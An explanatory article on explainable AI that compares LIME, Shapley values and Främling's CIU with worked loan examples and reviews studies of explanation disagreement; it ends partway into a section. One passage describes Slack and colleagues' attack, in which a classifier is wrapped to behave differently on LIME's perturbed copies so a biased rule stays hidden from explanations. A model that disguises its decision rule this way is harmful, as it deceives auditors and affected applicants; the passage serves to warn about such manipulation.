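# Explanations of AI decisions: are they faithful, understandable and validated across plots, text and numbers?

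## What does a person need from an explanation of an AI decision?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a particular output. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, programs whose makers fitted the decision rules to past examples instead of writing them by hand. Many such models are too complex for anyone to read, so a second program often produces the explanation as a plot, a text or a set of numbers.

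In an imaginary example, a bank uses a model to estimate how likely each applicant is to repay a loan, and it lends only if the estimate is at least 60 per cent. One applicant's estimate is 42 per cent, so the bank refuses her. With the refusal, it sends her a bar chart in which the longest bar is for her existing debt, three sentences about her debts and the short time she has spent in her present job, and a table of scores (existing debt −0.14, time in present job −0.08, income +0.03). She is the explainee, the person who receives an explanation. Other people, such as the developer who built the model and the auditor who has to judge whether the bank may keep using it, will want explanations of it for other reasons.

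### Models, predictions and explanations

A model's inputs, here debt, income and so on, are its features. Researchers in machine learning call any output a prediction, including a diagnosis from an X-ray. A model is a black box if a person can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation between them, either because the owner keeps it secret or because there is too much of it.

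People can read some models directly, such as decision trees. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call these models self-interpretable in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They report that some researchers think a readable model must be less accurate, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases it need not be. Rudin also argues that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions without proof that no readable model does as well.

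A black box is usually explained with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. The method often needs no access to the inside of the model. It sends the model chosen inputs, records the outputs, and works out from these what each feature contributed. LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods, give each feature an influence score, a signed number showing how much the feature raised or lowered one prediction relative to a reference point called the baseline. In the applicant's table, the baseline is the average applicant's estimate, 61 per cent, and the three scores add up to the difference between that and her estimate of 42 per cent.

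When a separate program explains a model's prediction, the explanation can be wrong about the model. Sokol and Flach (2020) argue in *Explainability Fact Sheets* that this error should be measured, but that the question of truthfulness does not arise when a model explains itself.

The applicant's table is a local explanation, which covers a single prediction. A global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model, for instance with a curve showing how the estimate changes on average as debt rises. A local explanation may not apply to other cases, since debt could weigh most in her case but little in her neighbour's. Sokol and Flach warn that LIME's scores for tabular data hold only for the case that produced them.

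An explanation can take the form of a plot, text or numbers, and these forms differ in how much information they can hold. A plot can show at most three dimensions, or four if it is animated. A table can hold any number of features, but it becomes harder to read with each one.

### Four requirements, and how they come apart

The applicant can ask four things of the explanation the bank has sent her. It should be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model behaves. It should be understandable, so that she draws correct conclusions from it. It should be validated, meaning that someone has gathered evidence from outside the explanation method to show that the method's explanations are right for their intended use. And it should be consistent across forms, with the chart, the sentences and the table making the same claims about the same prediction.

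An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision, whether or not the model's reasons were good. If the model marks people down for their postcode, a faithful explanation has to name the postcode, however bad a reason that is for refusing a loan. Phillips and colleagues likewise separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since either can be good while the other is poor. People can also feel that they understand a model when they don't. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a seminar at the German computer-science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, lists perceived and actual understanding as separate criteria. A questionnaire can measure perceived understanding, but measuring actual understanding requires a test of whether the person's picture of the model is accurate.

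Suppose the three sentences had given low income as the reason for the refusal. They are short and free of jargon, and the applicant understands them fully, but they are false of the model because her income did not count against her. She spends a year finding a better-paid job and applies again with the same debts, and the bank refuses her again.

The opposite failure is an accurate table that the reader cannot use. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that recommends a change in a patient's medication and supports it with the scores age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. Even if every score is correct, the practitioner still does not know why the change makes clinical sense. The problem can be worse when models use features that nobody would recognise, as they often do. Sokol and Flach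 contrast a room's temperature, which anyone can understand, with the squared sum of its temperature and its height.

Agreement between forms is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forms may share a source. If one program draws the bar chart from the table of scores and a language model writes the three sentences from the same table, the chart and text will match even when the scores are false. Someone could also cause this deliberately. Slack and colleagues, whose attack Phillips and colleagues describe, exploited the fact that LIME queries a model with slightly altered copies of a real case. They wrapped a classifier in an extra layer that changed its outputs on the altered copies but not its decisions on real cases. A lender with a biased model could do the same. The model would apply the biased rule to real applicants and a harmless rule to the altered copies, so the chart and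 text would agree with each other but describe a rule that was never applied to real applicants.

An explanation may also be true, clear and consistent, but if nobody has checked it, the applicant has no good reason to believe it. Experts can test explanations on the real task, or lay people can test them on a simplified one. Explanations can also be tested without human participants, on simulated data for which the right explanation, the ground truth, is known in advance. In each case, the validation applies only to the use that was tested. Sokol and Flach ask for tests in a setting similar to the intended one. A trial in which engineers used influence scores to find bugs is not evidence that loan applicants can use those scores.

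Consistency is partly related to faithfulness. If the chart, text and table describe the same prediction, measured from the same baseline, a contradiction between them proves that at least one is false, although it does not show which. An applicant can therefore detect some errors by comparing the text with the table, without access to the model. However, agreement between them does not prove that they are true.

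### Where the requirements come from

Sokol and Flach searched the research literature for properties of explanation methods that other authors had proposed or had used without stating them. They grouped these under five headings: functional (which models and data a method works with), operational (how people interact with it), usability, safety (including what an explanation leaks about the training data) and validation. The list has some three dozen entries, which the maker of a method, or anyone else familiar with it, can fill in and publish as a fact sheet. Faithfulness appears there as soundness. Several entries bear on understandability, among them complexity, brevity and coherence with what the person receiving the explanation already believes. As a demonstration, they filled in a sheet for LIME, which showed several weaknesses. Its explanations may change from one run to the next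 because the method relies on random samples, and they do not identify causes or translate directly into advice.

The entry closest to consistency across forms is "explanation invariance", which means that similar cases should receive similar explanations, repeated runs should give the same explanation and, ideally, different methods should give comparable ones. The list does not include agreement between a plot and its caption, although Sokol and Flach note that a mixture of media is sometimes necessary.

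NIST's version is shorter. Phillips and colleagues, who drew on a public workshop and a period of public comment, propose four principles:

- explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
- meaningful: the intended audience can understand them;
- explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output;
- knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

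The first two principles together require only an intelligible explanation, so accuracy needs its own principle. The knowledge limits principle matches none of the applicant's four requirements. Its example is a bird classifier that, given a picture of an apple, should answer that it found no bird instead of naming a species. Neither validation nor agreement between formats is one of the principles.

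Phillips and colleagues also recognise a tension between accuracy and meaningfulness. A neuroscience professor will describe a finding in full to a colleague but only outline it for an undergraduate, omitting details that a complete account would need. Phillips and colleagues conclude that measures of accuracy must be flexible. However, omission is a different fault from misstatement. A three-sentence explanation cannot mention forty features, but it can avoid naming a wrong one. Human explanations do not provide an easy standard either, because Phillips and colleagues' review of the psychological literature found that people's explanations of their own judgements are largely unreliable.

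The fact sheets, like many other lists, set their requirements side by side. Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, object that this hides how some requirements depend on others. They draw requirements as points in a graph, with an arrow from one to another where the first must hold before it makes sense to pursue the second. More basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness come before goals such as trust and accountability. In their first case, a person oversees an AI system and must catch its errors, and the final goals are responsibility and performance. In their second, a compulsory legal audit, the final goals are legal compliance and informed consent. The graphs also show which requirements researchers can already build and measure. In the oversight case, these include faithfulness but not understandability, which is widely discussed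 but lacks a precise definition.

This order rests on argument, since nobody has measured the dependencies. Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as conceptual models that reflect their own judgement, and they invite others to draw different ones. The argument is convincing for trust, at least, because an applicant who trusts a false explanation is worse off than one who doubts it.

### Applicants, doctors, developers and auditors

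Whether an explanation is understandable depends on who is reading it. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort the people who receive explanations into four groups by what they know and want: subjects (the people a decision affects), operators (who use the model's outputs in their work), developers, and validators (who check the model).

| Explainee | Group | Knowledge of the domain | Technical knowledge | Goal | Scope that usually fits |
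|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant | Subject | Low | Low | Understand or contest the decision | Local |
| Doctor | Operator | High | Low | Use the output in a decision | Local |
| Developer | Developer | Low | High | Debug and improve the model | Global |
| Auditor | Validator | Medium | Medium | Assess fairness, robustness and compliance | Global |

An applicant needs a reason that she can contest or act on. Sokol and Flach compare an explanation based on the applicant's number of open loans with one based on her age, and she can act only on the first. A doctor can test a recommendation against medical knowledge that the developer lacks, but often has to do so immediately. A developer wants technical detail, including detail that would confuse anyone else. For an auditor, who must judge the model as a whole, Stumpf and colleagues emphasize fidelity, stability (similar cases receive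 similar explanations), coverage of as many cases as possible and actual understanding. These groups overlap, for example when a developer carries out the audit.

One refusal may therefore need two explanations. In an example from Meske and colleagues, a loan officer has a feature importance report for regulatory compliance and a narrative for the applicant. Consistency between the two is a practical concern, because neither an auditor who sees only the numbers nor an applicant who sees only the narrative can notice a conflict.

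Some researchers doubt that an explanation must describe the model's computation. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined explanations as well-founded arguments for why a conclusion is valid, whether or not they reflect what the model did. Meske and colleagues distinguish "How did the model arrive at this output?" from "Why does this make sense?" They hold that practitioners need an answer to the second question, but that the answer must still be faithful and truthful. They interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts, which is enough to show that the need exists but not how common it is.

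The disagreement seems to depend on what the person receiving the explanation is about to do. A nurse deciding whether to change a dose may be well served by a sound medical argument for the change, wherever it came from. But if the refused applicant's postcode actually lowered the estimate, a sound argument that the bank could have refused her because of her debts is of no use to her.

Researchers often don't test whether explanations help any of these people. Simone Stumpf, of the University of Glasgow, complained at Dagstuhl that many XAI studies "are never evaluated with humans". She recalled that the field's original vision, in 2016, was to help users who have no real knowledge of AI. The published summary of her talk gives no count, so her claim is an experienced researcher's judgement, not a measurement. Yet Timo Speith, of the University of Bayreuth, reported at the same seminar that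 he had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable systems across 160 publications.

Sokol and Flach point to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do, and to evidence that merely presenting an explanation makes people more inclined to believe it. A false explanation can therefore score high on satisfaction in trials with people. For this reason, the Dagstuhl participants want researchers to check that an explanation is correct about the model before testing whether people understand it.

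## How do influence methods arrive at their scores?

Nobody can check whether an influence score is true of a model without knowing what the score measures. The −0.14 for existing debt in the refused applicant's table depends on which altered inputs the method's designers chose to send to the model, how they combined the outputs, and whom they compared the applicant with. LIME and SHAP differ in these choices. Kary Främling, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden and Aalto University in Finland, argues that people who receive explanations often want to know how much a feature could still change the outcome, and that neither method shows this. He has developed a rival method that measures it.

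### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates the black box with a much simpler model that only has to be right near one case. A short enough piece of a curve looks almost straight, and LIME relies on the black box behaving in the same way. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. LIME describes the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent. In a text these are the words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
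2. It makes thousands of copies of the case with a random selection of parts removed (a removed patch turns grey), and records the model's output for each copy.
3. It weights each copy by closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. An identical copy has a weight of 1, a copy at distance σ has 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance has 0.02.
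4. It fits a linear model to the weighted copies. The coefficients of that model are the influence scores.

In the last step, LIME looks for the linear model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the black box's output for one altered copy, g(z′) is the linear model's output for the same copy, and π(z) is the copy's weight. An error on a close copy therefore adds more to the total than an equal error on a distant one. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a fixed number of features with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks most coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients of the selected features. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest that combined 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction of an image-recognition network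 took about ten minutes.

They also applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. But for one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data that would not hold elsewhere.

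LIME can't delete words from a loan application as it does from text, so it changes the feature values instead. *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* (Främling, Westberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for tables that draws new values from normal distributions with the same mean and spread as the training data. These samples don't depend on the applicant, so only their weights make the result local. The software also sorts numerical values into bands, so a score belongs to a statement such as "petal width above 0.3 and at most 1.3" rather than to the exact value.

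Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits of LIME. The parts it scores may be unable to express what the model does. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs as retro, removing patches of the image will not reveal this. And if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no linear model will fit it well. LIME can measure how well its linear model fits, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users that measure. When Främling and colleagues explained how a random forest had identified an iris from its petals and sepals, LIME produced a bar chart for each of the three possible species, even though the fit was below 0.1 for all three, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

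*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the random sampling that makes LIME's scores shift as one source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Stability also varies with the model. On a data set of German credit applicants, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) gives LIME a stability index of 0.79 with a random forest and 0.64 with LightGBM, another tree-based model. Higher values mean steadier explanations, and SHAP's were higher throughout.

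### Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory, published by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a pay-off among players who earned it together. The features are the players, and the pay-off is the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Players join one at a time, and each is credited with the change in the pay-off when it joins. A player's final share is the average of these changes over all possible orders of joining.

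Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or collateral, and records an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The applicant has both, and the baseline is an applicant with neither. If the guarantor is added first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and adding the collateral then changes nothing. If the collateral is added first, it accounts for the whole increase instead. Each feature's score is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 0.5.

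In general, with M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The difference in the last bracket is how much the expected output changes when feature i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With four features, the fraction is 1/4 when S is empty or contains all three others, and 1/12 when S contains one or two of them.

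Shapley values add up exactly. If φ₀ is the baseline, then

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy and add two more conditions, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency, in their sense, means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values meet all three conditions. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the theorem and its proof. LIME's scores also form a sum, but Ribeiro and colleagues chose its weights by rule of thumb, so LIME violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

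The theorem takes v as given, but someone has to choose how v fills in missing values, because a model cannot process an application with no income on it. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over people who share the applicant's known values, but for practical calculation they often assume that the features are independent and average over everybody. The results can differ a great deal when features are related. For example, a model might ignore postcodes in a city where postcode and income are closely related. On Lundberg and Lee's definition, the postcode can still receive a score, because knowing it changes what income to expect. Under the assumption of independence it scores zero, which correctly reflects the model, but the calculation then uses combinations of income and postcode that hardly ever occur. Främling and colleagues use the independent version in their comparison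 because they want scores that describe the model itself. Two programs can therefore compute Shapley values correctly for the same prediction and give different scores.

### How SHAP estimates the scores

The number of possible feature sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to more than a billion for thirty. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five explanation methods on data with known right answers and report that exact methods became infeasible beyond ten features. Most software therefore estimates the scores instead of calculating them exactly.

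The older approach estimates a feature's Shapley value by sampling. The program picks a random person from the data and a random order of features, then replaces that person's values with the applicant's, one at a time in that order. It records how much the output changes when the feature in question is replaced. The average of these changes approaches the Shapley value over many repetitions.

Lundberg and Lee's own Kernel SHAP uses LIME's procedure with different weights. It switches features on and off and fits a linear model to the outputs, as LIME does, but the weight of a combination with s of the M features switched on is

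(M − 1) / ( C(M, s) × s × (M − s) )

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. With four features, a combination with one or three switched on has a weight of 0.25, and a combination with two has 0.125. LIME would give little weight to a copy with three of four features removed, since it is far from the original. In Kernel SHAP it counts as much as a copy with only one removed, because it shows what the remaining feature does alone. When all features are on or all are off, the weight is infinite. This forces the linear model to reproduce both the prediction and the baseline exactly, so the scores add up.

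For some kinds of model, shortcuts make sampling unnecessary. If the model is a weighted sum and the features are independent, the Shapley value is simply

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − E(xᵢ))

that is, the feature's weight times the distance between the applicant's value and the average. Tree-based models have their own algorithm, TreeSHAP. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) presents SHAP values as a repair for the scores then in use for such models, which could fall when a feature's effect on the model rose.

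TreeSHAP is much faster than Kernel SHAP. In *Comparing machine learning classifier models in discriminating cognitively unimpaired older adults*, a study of the Alzheimer's disease spectrum, an explanation took 6.78 seconds on average with Kernel SHAP and less than 0.01 seconds with TreeSHAP, though the two methods were used on different models. LIME took less than 0.1 seconds in both cases, but its scores were less robust than SHAP's for every model tested.

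### One applicant, two baselines

A lender scores applicants with the formula

f = 0.4 × income + 0.3 × credit history + 0.2 × savings + 0.1 × account age

Each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 0.6. One applicant has the values 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, so her score is 0.56 and she gets no loan. Such a formula is a good test because anyone can read it without help and the shortcut for weighted sums gives the exact Shapley values.

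The average applicant has 0.5 on every feature and scores 0.50. Approved applicants average 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and score 0.73.

| Feature | Weight | Her value | Shapley value against average applicants | Shapley value against approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Credit history | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| Savings | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Account age | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
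| Sum | | | +0.06 | −0.17 |

Her savings are the only thing that counts against her when she is compared with average applicants, but her income is the main adverse reason when she is compared with approved applicants. Both columns use the same model, applicant and method, and both are exact and add up as they should.

The average baseline is a poor choice for explaining a refusal. Her scores sum to +0.06, so they explain why she did slightly better than average, but she wants to know why she did worse than the people who got loans. The natural baseline for that question is the approved applicants. A lender that must by law state its main reasons for a refusal has to choose a baseline before it can name them. Software usually sets the baseline by default, and Främling (2022) notes in *Contextual Importance and Utility* that the most common one is the average prediction over the training data.

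LIME also has a baseline, though a less obvious one. Each coefficient compares copies of the input that keep a part with copies that lack it, so the score depends on what LIME replaces the part with, such as a grey patch in a photograph.

### Influence and importance

Income scores zero in the column for average applicants, even though it has the largest weight of any feature and raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would be enough to get the loan. The zero is correct, but it does not mean that income is irrelevant to the decision.

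Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, distinguishes importance from influence. Importance is how much the output can change when a feature's value changes. Influence is how far the feature's current value moves the output above or below a baseline. He illustrates this with a university student's average grade, in which each course is weighted by its credits. The credits are the course's importance, and the grade is how well the student did in it. The calculation involves no influence until someone compares the student with others, for instance with the average of the same year.

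Främling's method, Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), separately measures how important a feature is and how favourable its current value is. It draws on multi-attribute utility theory, a part of decision theory that describes a preference as a weighted sum of how good each attribute is. Främling first proposed CIU in 1995, but no new paper on it appeared between 1996 and 2019. This gap is not necessarily due to a lack of merit, since *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (2024) attributes part of the popularity of LIME and SHAP to their open-source software.

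To find the importance of a feature, CIU holds all other features at the applicant's values and varies that one over its whole range. It tries every possible value of a categorical feature. For a numerical feature, it tries the present value, the smallest, the largest and a number of random values in between. If yminᵢ and ymaxᵢ are the lowest and highest outputs it finds, and MIN and MAX are the lowest and highest outputs possible for the model, contextual importance is

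CIᵢ = (ymaxᵢ − yminᵢ) / (MAX − MIN)

Contextual utility places the present output y within the range that the feature can produce:

CUᵢ = (y − yminᵢ) / (ymaxᵢ − yminᵢ)

Importance and utility both run from 0 to 1, and a higher output must be better for the applicant. In the loan example, changing income from 0 to 1 raises her score from 0.36 to 0.76. That change covers 0.4 of the possible range of scores, which is 0 to 1, so the importance of income is 0.4. Her actual score of 0.56 is halfway between 0.36 and 0.76, so the utility of her income is 0.5. For savings, the importance and utility are both 0.2. In a weighted sum like this one, the importances equal the weights, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for every applicant, regardless of whom the lender compares her with.

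Multiplying a feature's importance by one minus its utility gives the most her score could rise through that feature alone: 0.20 for income, 0.16 for savings, 0.05 for account age and 0.03 for credit history. Credit history has the second-largest weight, but hers is already nearly perfect. Främling suggests using the two numbers this way to show people with a negative credit decision what they could improve. The numbers don't reflect which changes are possible for her. Doubling her savings from 0.2 to 0.4 would also bring her score to 0.60, and she may find that easier than raising her income.

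CIU still depends on the range chosen for each feature. If the lender extended the income range to include a few extremely rich applicants, and the formula's output kept rising by the same amount with each extra pound, income would become more important.

For comparison with LIME and SHAP, Främling also defines a contextual influence, CI × (CU − φ₀), where φ₀ is normally 0.5. In the loan example this gives 0, +0.12, −0.06 and 0. These match the Shapley values calculated against average applicants, but only because the average applicant happens to be in the middle of every range.

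### Främling's experiments

In the 2023 paper, Främling tested CIU, Shapley values and LIME on four models. One learned the same weighted sum as in the loan example, and another learned a known curved function of four features. The other two used real data to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* and which adults earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. He explained one case per model 50 times with each method.

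For the weighted sum, the test case had a value of 0.5 on every feature, where each feature's exact influence is zero. Averaged over the 50 runs, the scores from the Shapley and LIME software were within 0.004 of zero, but scores from single runs fell on both sides of it, so a feature could count in favour of the outcome in one run and against it in the next. The bar charts changed with every run, while CIU's values stayed the same. CIU's numerical sampling always includes a feature's smallest and largest values, and a weighted sum has its lowest and highest outputs at those values, so the random samples in between have no effect.

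The sign changes are a hazard for explainees, because a bar chart without error bars makes a random fluctuation look like a reason, but they are poor evidence against Shapley values as such. An estimate of a quantity that is exactly zero will be positive about half the time and negative the other half, and Främling selected mostly cases with average feature values, because these show the difference between influence and importance most clearly. Taking four times as many samples also roughly halves the scatter. Främling and colleagues had accepted in 2021 that enough sampling guarantees the fidelity of Shapley values to their definition, though the computation required grows steeply with the number of features. All four models were weighted sums or tree ensembles, for which shortcuts exist. The formula for weighted sums gives zero for his first case without any sampling. Främling left out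 such model-specific methods because he was comparing methods that work on any model.

On the curved function, the methods disagree in a way that more samples would not fix. One feature is squared, so its value of 0.59 in this case contributes 0.35. The average contribution over the whole range is about 0.33, so the Shapley value is slightly positive (Främling measured +0.011). Contextual influence is −0.049 because it compares 0.35 with the middle of the contribution's range, 0.5. Another feature had the value 0.81, which contributes −0.12. Its Shapley value and contextual influence were both negative, but its LIME score was +0.216, probably because of the bands in the LIME software. That feature contributes 0.06 on average in the top quarter of its range and −0.15 in the rest, and the difference, 0.21, is close to LIME's score.

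In the *Titanic* example, a random forest gave "Johnny D", an eight-year-old boy travelling first class, a 63.6 per cent chance of survival.

| Feature | Contextual importance | Contextual utility | Shapley value | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.637 | 0.899 | +0.749 | +0.203 |
| Gender | 0.334 | 0 | −0.070 | −0.419 |
| Siblings or spouse aboard | 0.256 | 0.992 | +0.011 | +0.006 |
| Parents or children aboard | 0.244 | 0 | −0.011 | +0.023 |
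| Class | 0.212 | 0.698 | +0.116 | +0.030 |
| Fare | 0.210 | 0.373 | −0.056 | +0.090 |
| Port of embarkation | 0.074 | 1 | +0.015 | +0.096 |

The Shapley values indicate that Johnny would probably survive because he was a child, and that his gender hardly mattered. Being male was the strongest factor in LIME's scores. Främling judges that the Shapley values overstate age and LIME overstates gender.

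The Shapley column, however, cannot be right as it stands. Shapley values must add up to the prediction minus the baseline, which here is an average probability of survival. The seven scores add up to 0.754 and the prediction is 0.636, so the baseline would have to be −0.118, but a probability cannot be negative. Either the scores are on some other scale or the estimates are badly off, so they are weak evidence that Shapley values overstate anything. Främling also reports a contextual influence of 0.508 for age, twice what the formula in the same paper gives. The factor of two matches the scale from −1 to 1 in his 2022 paper, but it means the number can't be compared directly with the Shapley value.

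The income data raise a similar doubt. In the text, Främling presents capital gain as the most important feature for the 27-year-old whose case he explains, and its value as among the best possible. But in his table, capital gain has an importance of 0.241 and a utility of only 0.218, while marital status has 0.520 and 1.

The same data do illustrate his distinction when averaged over many people. Capital gain accounts for 29.9 per cent of total contextual importance but 14.0 per cent of the total by average absolute Shapley value. Few people have large capital gains, so the feature seldom moves a prediction far from the average, but a large gain would move almost anyone's prediction that far.

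### What CIU can miss

Främling designed CIU, wrote the software and ran the tests, and some of the criteria favour his method. In the 2021 comparison, he and his colleagues checked each explanation against curves of the model's output as one feature varied. CIU takes its values from those same curves, so it was almost certain to pass. Most people on the *Titanic* died, so the boy's predicted 61 per cent chance of survival in that experiment was well above average, and the definition of Shapley values should produce mostly positive scores for him. Främling and his colleagues nonetheless doubted the scores because nearly all of them were positive. Their criticism of LIME is better founded. For a Boston neighbourhood with high house prices, LIME ranked a yes-or-no variable for the Charles River first of 13 features, whereas it ranked fourth by Shapley value and seventh by contextual influence.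 CIU and Shapley values gave similar results for the irises and the houses.

CIU has a more basic problem when features can replace each other. The applicant with both a guarantor and collateral would keep her approval if she lost either one. Changing one feature at a time therefore never changes the output, so CIU gives both an importance of zero, although together they are the whole reason for the approval. Främling's 2022 paper includes this case in a table for the logical function OR, where the utilities are undefined because the formula divides by zero. CIU can also vary several features jointly, which would give the pair an importance of 1, but someone must know which features to group. The Shapley values of 0.5 each at least show that both features contributed.

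CIU also tests the model on impossible inputs. An eight-year-old passenger can have at most two parents and no children on board, but CIU tries every number of parents and children up to the largest in the data. Främling acknowledges this problem and points out that LIME and Shapley values share it. He considers it harmless if the model's outputs for such inputs stay within their normal range, which he says is typical of tree ensembles. This seems too generous, because CIU calculates importance from only the lowest and highest outputs, so one impossible passenger can determine the score. The same passenger would have little effect on an average over many samples.

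Recent benchmarks provide little evidence about how good CIU is. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation (removing features) on 32 data sets, but did not test CIU. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of small tests with known answers, covers LIME, two estimators of Shapley values and three methods for neural networks. Främling co-wrote the survey *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025), but its worked demonstration includes only LIME and SHAP. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes CIU's explanations as faithful and as accounting for interactions, but that description does not fit the OR case when CIU varies one feature at a time. An earlier thesis by Canha, supervised by Främling, compared nine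 methods, including CIU, on heart disease data and found that CIU covered ten desirable properties better than the others.

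## Why do influence methods disagree, and how do practitioners choose?

Data scientists often run two or more influence methods on the same prediction and get conflicting answers, as Främling did when LIME and the Shapley values differed over how much being male mattered to Johnny D's survival. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked how common such conflicts are and what people do about them. They later revised the paper for peer review.

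Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP daily. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They were recruited partly through mailing lists on explainable machine learning, so these proportions may not hold for data scientists in general.

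All but one of the interviewees thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable, because a LIME score is a coefficient in a linear model and a Shapley value is a share of a pay-off. They looked instead at what the scores implied. A different set of top features, usually the first five or ten, counted as disagreement for 21 interviewees, opposite signs for 19, a different order among the top features for 18, and a different order between particular features, such as salary and credit score, for 16. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

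### Measuring disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Four of them take the k features with the largest scores in each explanation, ignoring the signs, and count how many match. Dividing the count by k gives a number from 0 to 1:

- feature agreement counts the features that appear in both lists;
- rank agreement counts those that also have the same position;
- sign agreement counts those that appear in both lists with the same sign;
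- signed rank agreement counts those with the same position and the same sign.

Suppose two methods explain why a bank refused a loan, and their top five features are these:

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing debt (−) | Existing debt (−) |
| 2 | Income (+) | Income (−) |
| 3 | Time in job (−) | Savings (−) |
| 4 | Savings (−) | Time in job (−) |
| 5 | Account age (+) | Postcode (−) |

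Four features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 4/5, or 0.8. Debt and income each have the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.4. Debt, savings and time in job each have the same sign in both lists, so sign agreement is 0.6. Only debt matches in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.2.

Rank agreement is strict, because swapping the third and fourth features lowers the score as much as swapping the first and fifth. Krishna and colleagues also tried a weighted version that gives partial credit when a feature's two ranks are close, and these two lists score 0.72 on it.

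Their other two measures compare the order of any set of features the user cares about. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. For the four shared features, that is five pairs out of six, or 0.83. Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and here it is 0.8. Depending on the measure, someone could therefore report 20 per cent or 83 per cent agreement between the same two explanations.

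### Six methods on four data sets

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on six models and four data sets. Two of the data sets were tables. One described 1,000 German credit applicants with 20 features each. The other used seven features each to describe 4,937 defendants whom a commercial program called COMPAS had rated for risk of reoffending. The third data set consisted of news sentences, and the fourth of photographs.

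Besides LIME and Kernel SHAP, they tested four methods that use the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes:

- Vanilla Gradient uses the gradient itself as the score.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input.
- Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input, then multiplies it by the distance between them.

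Tree-based models have no useful gradient, so on those Krishna and colleagues compared only LIME and Kernel SHAP.

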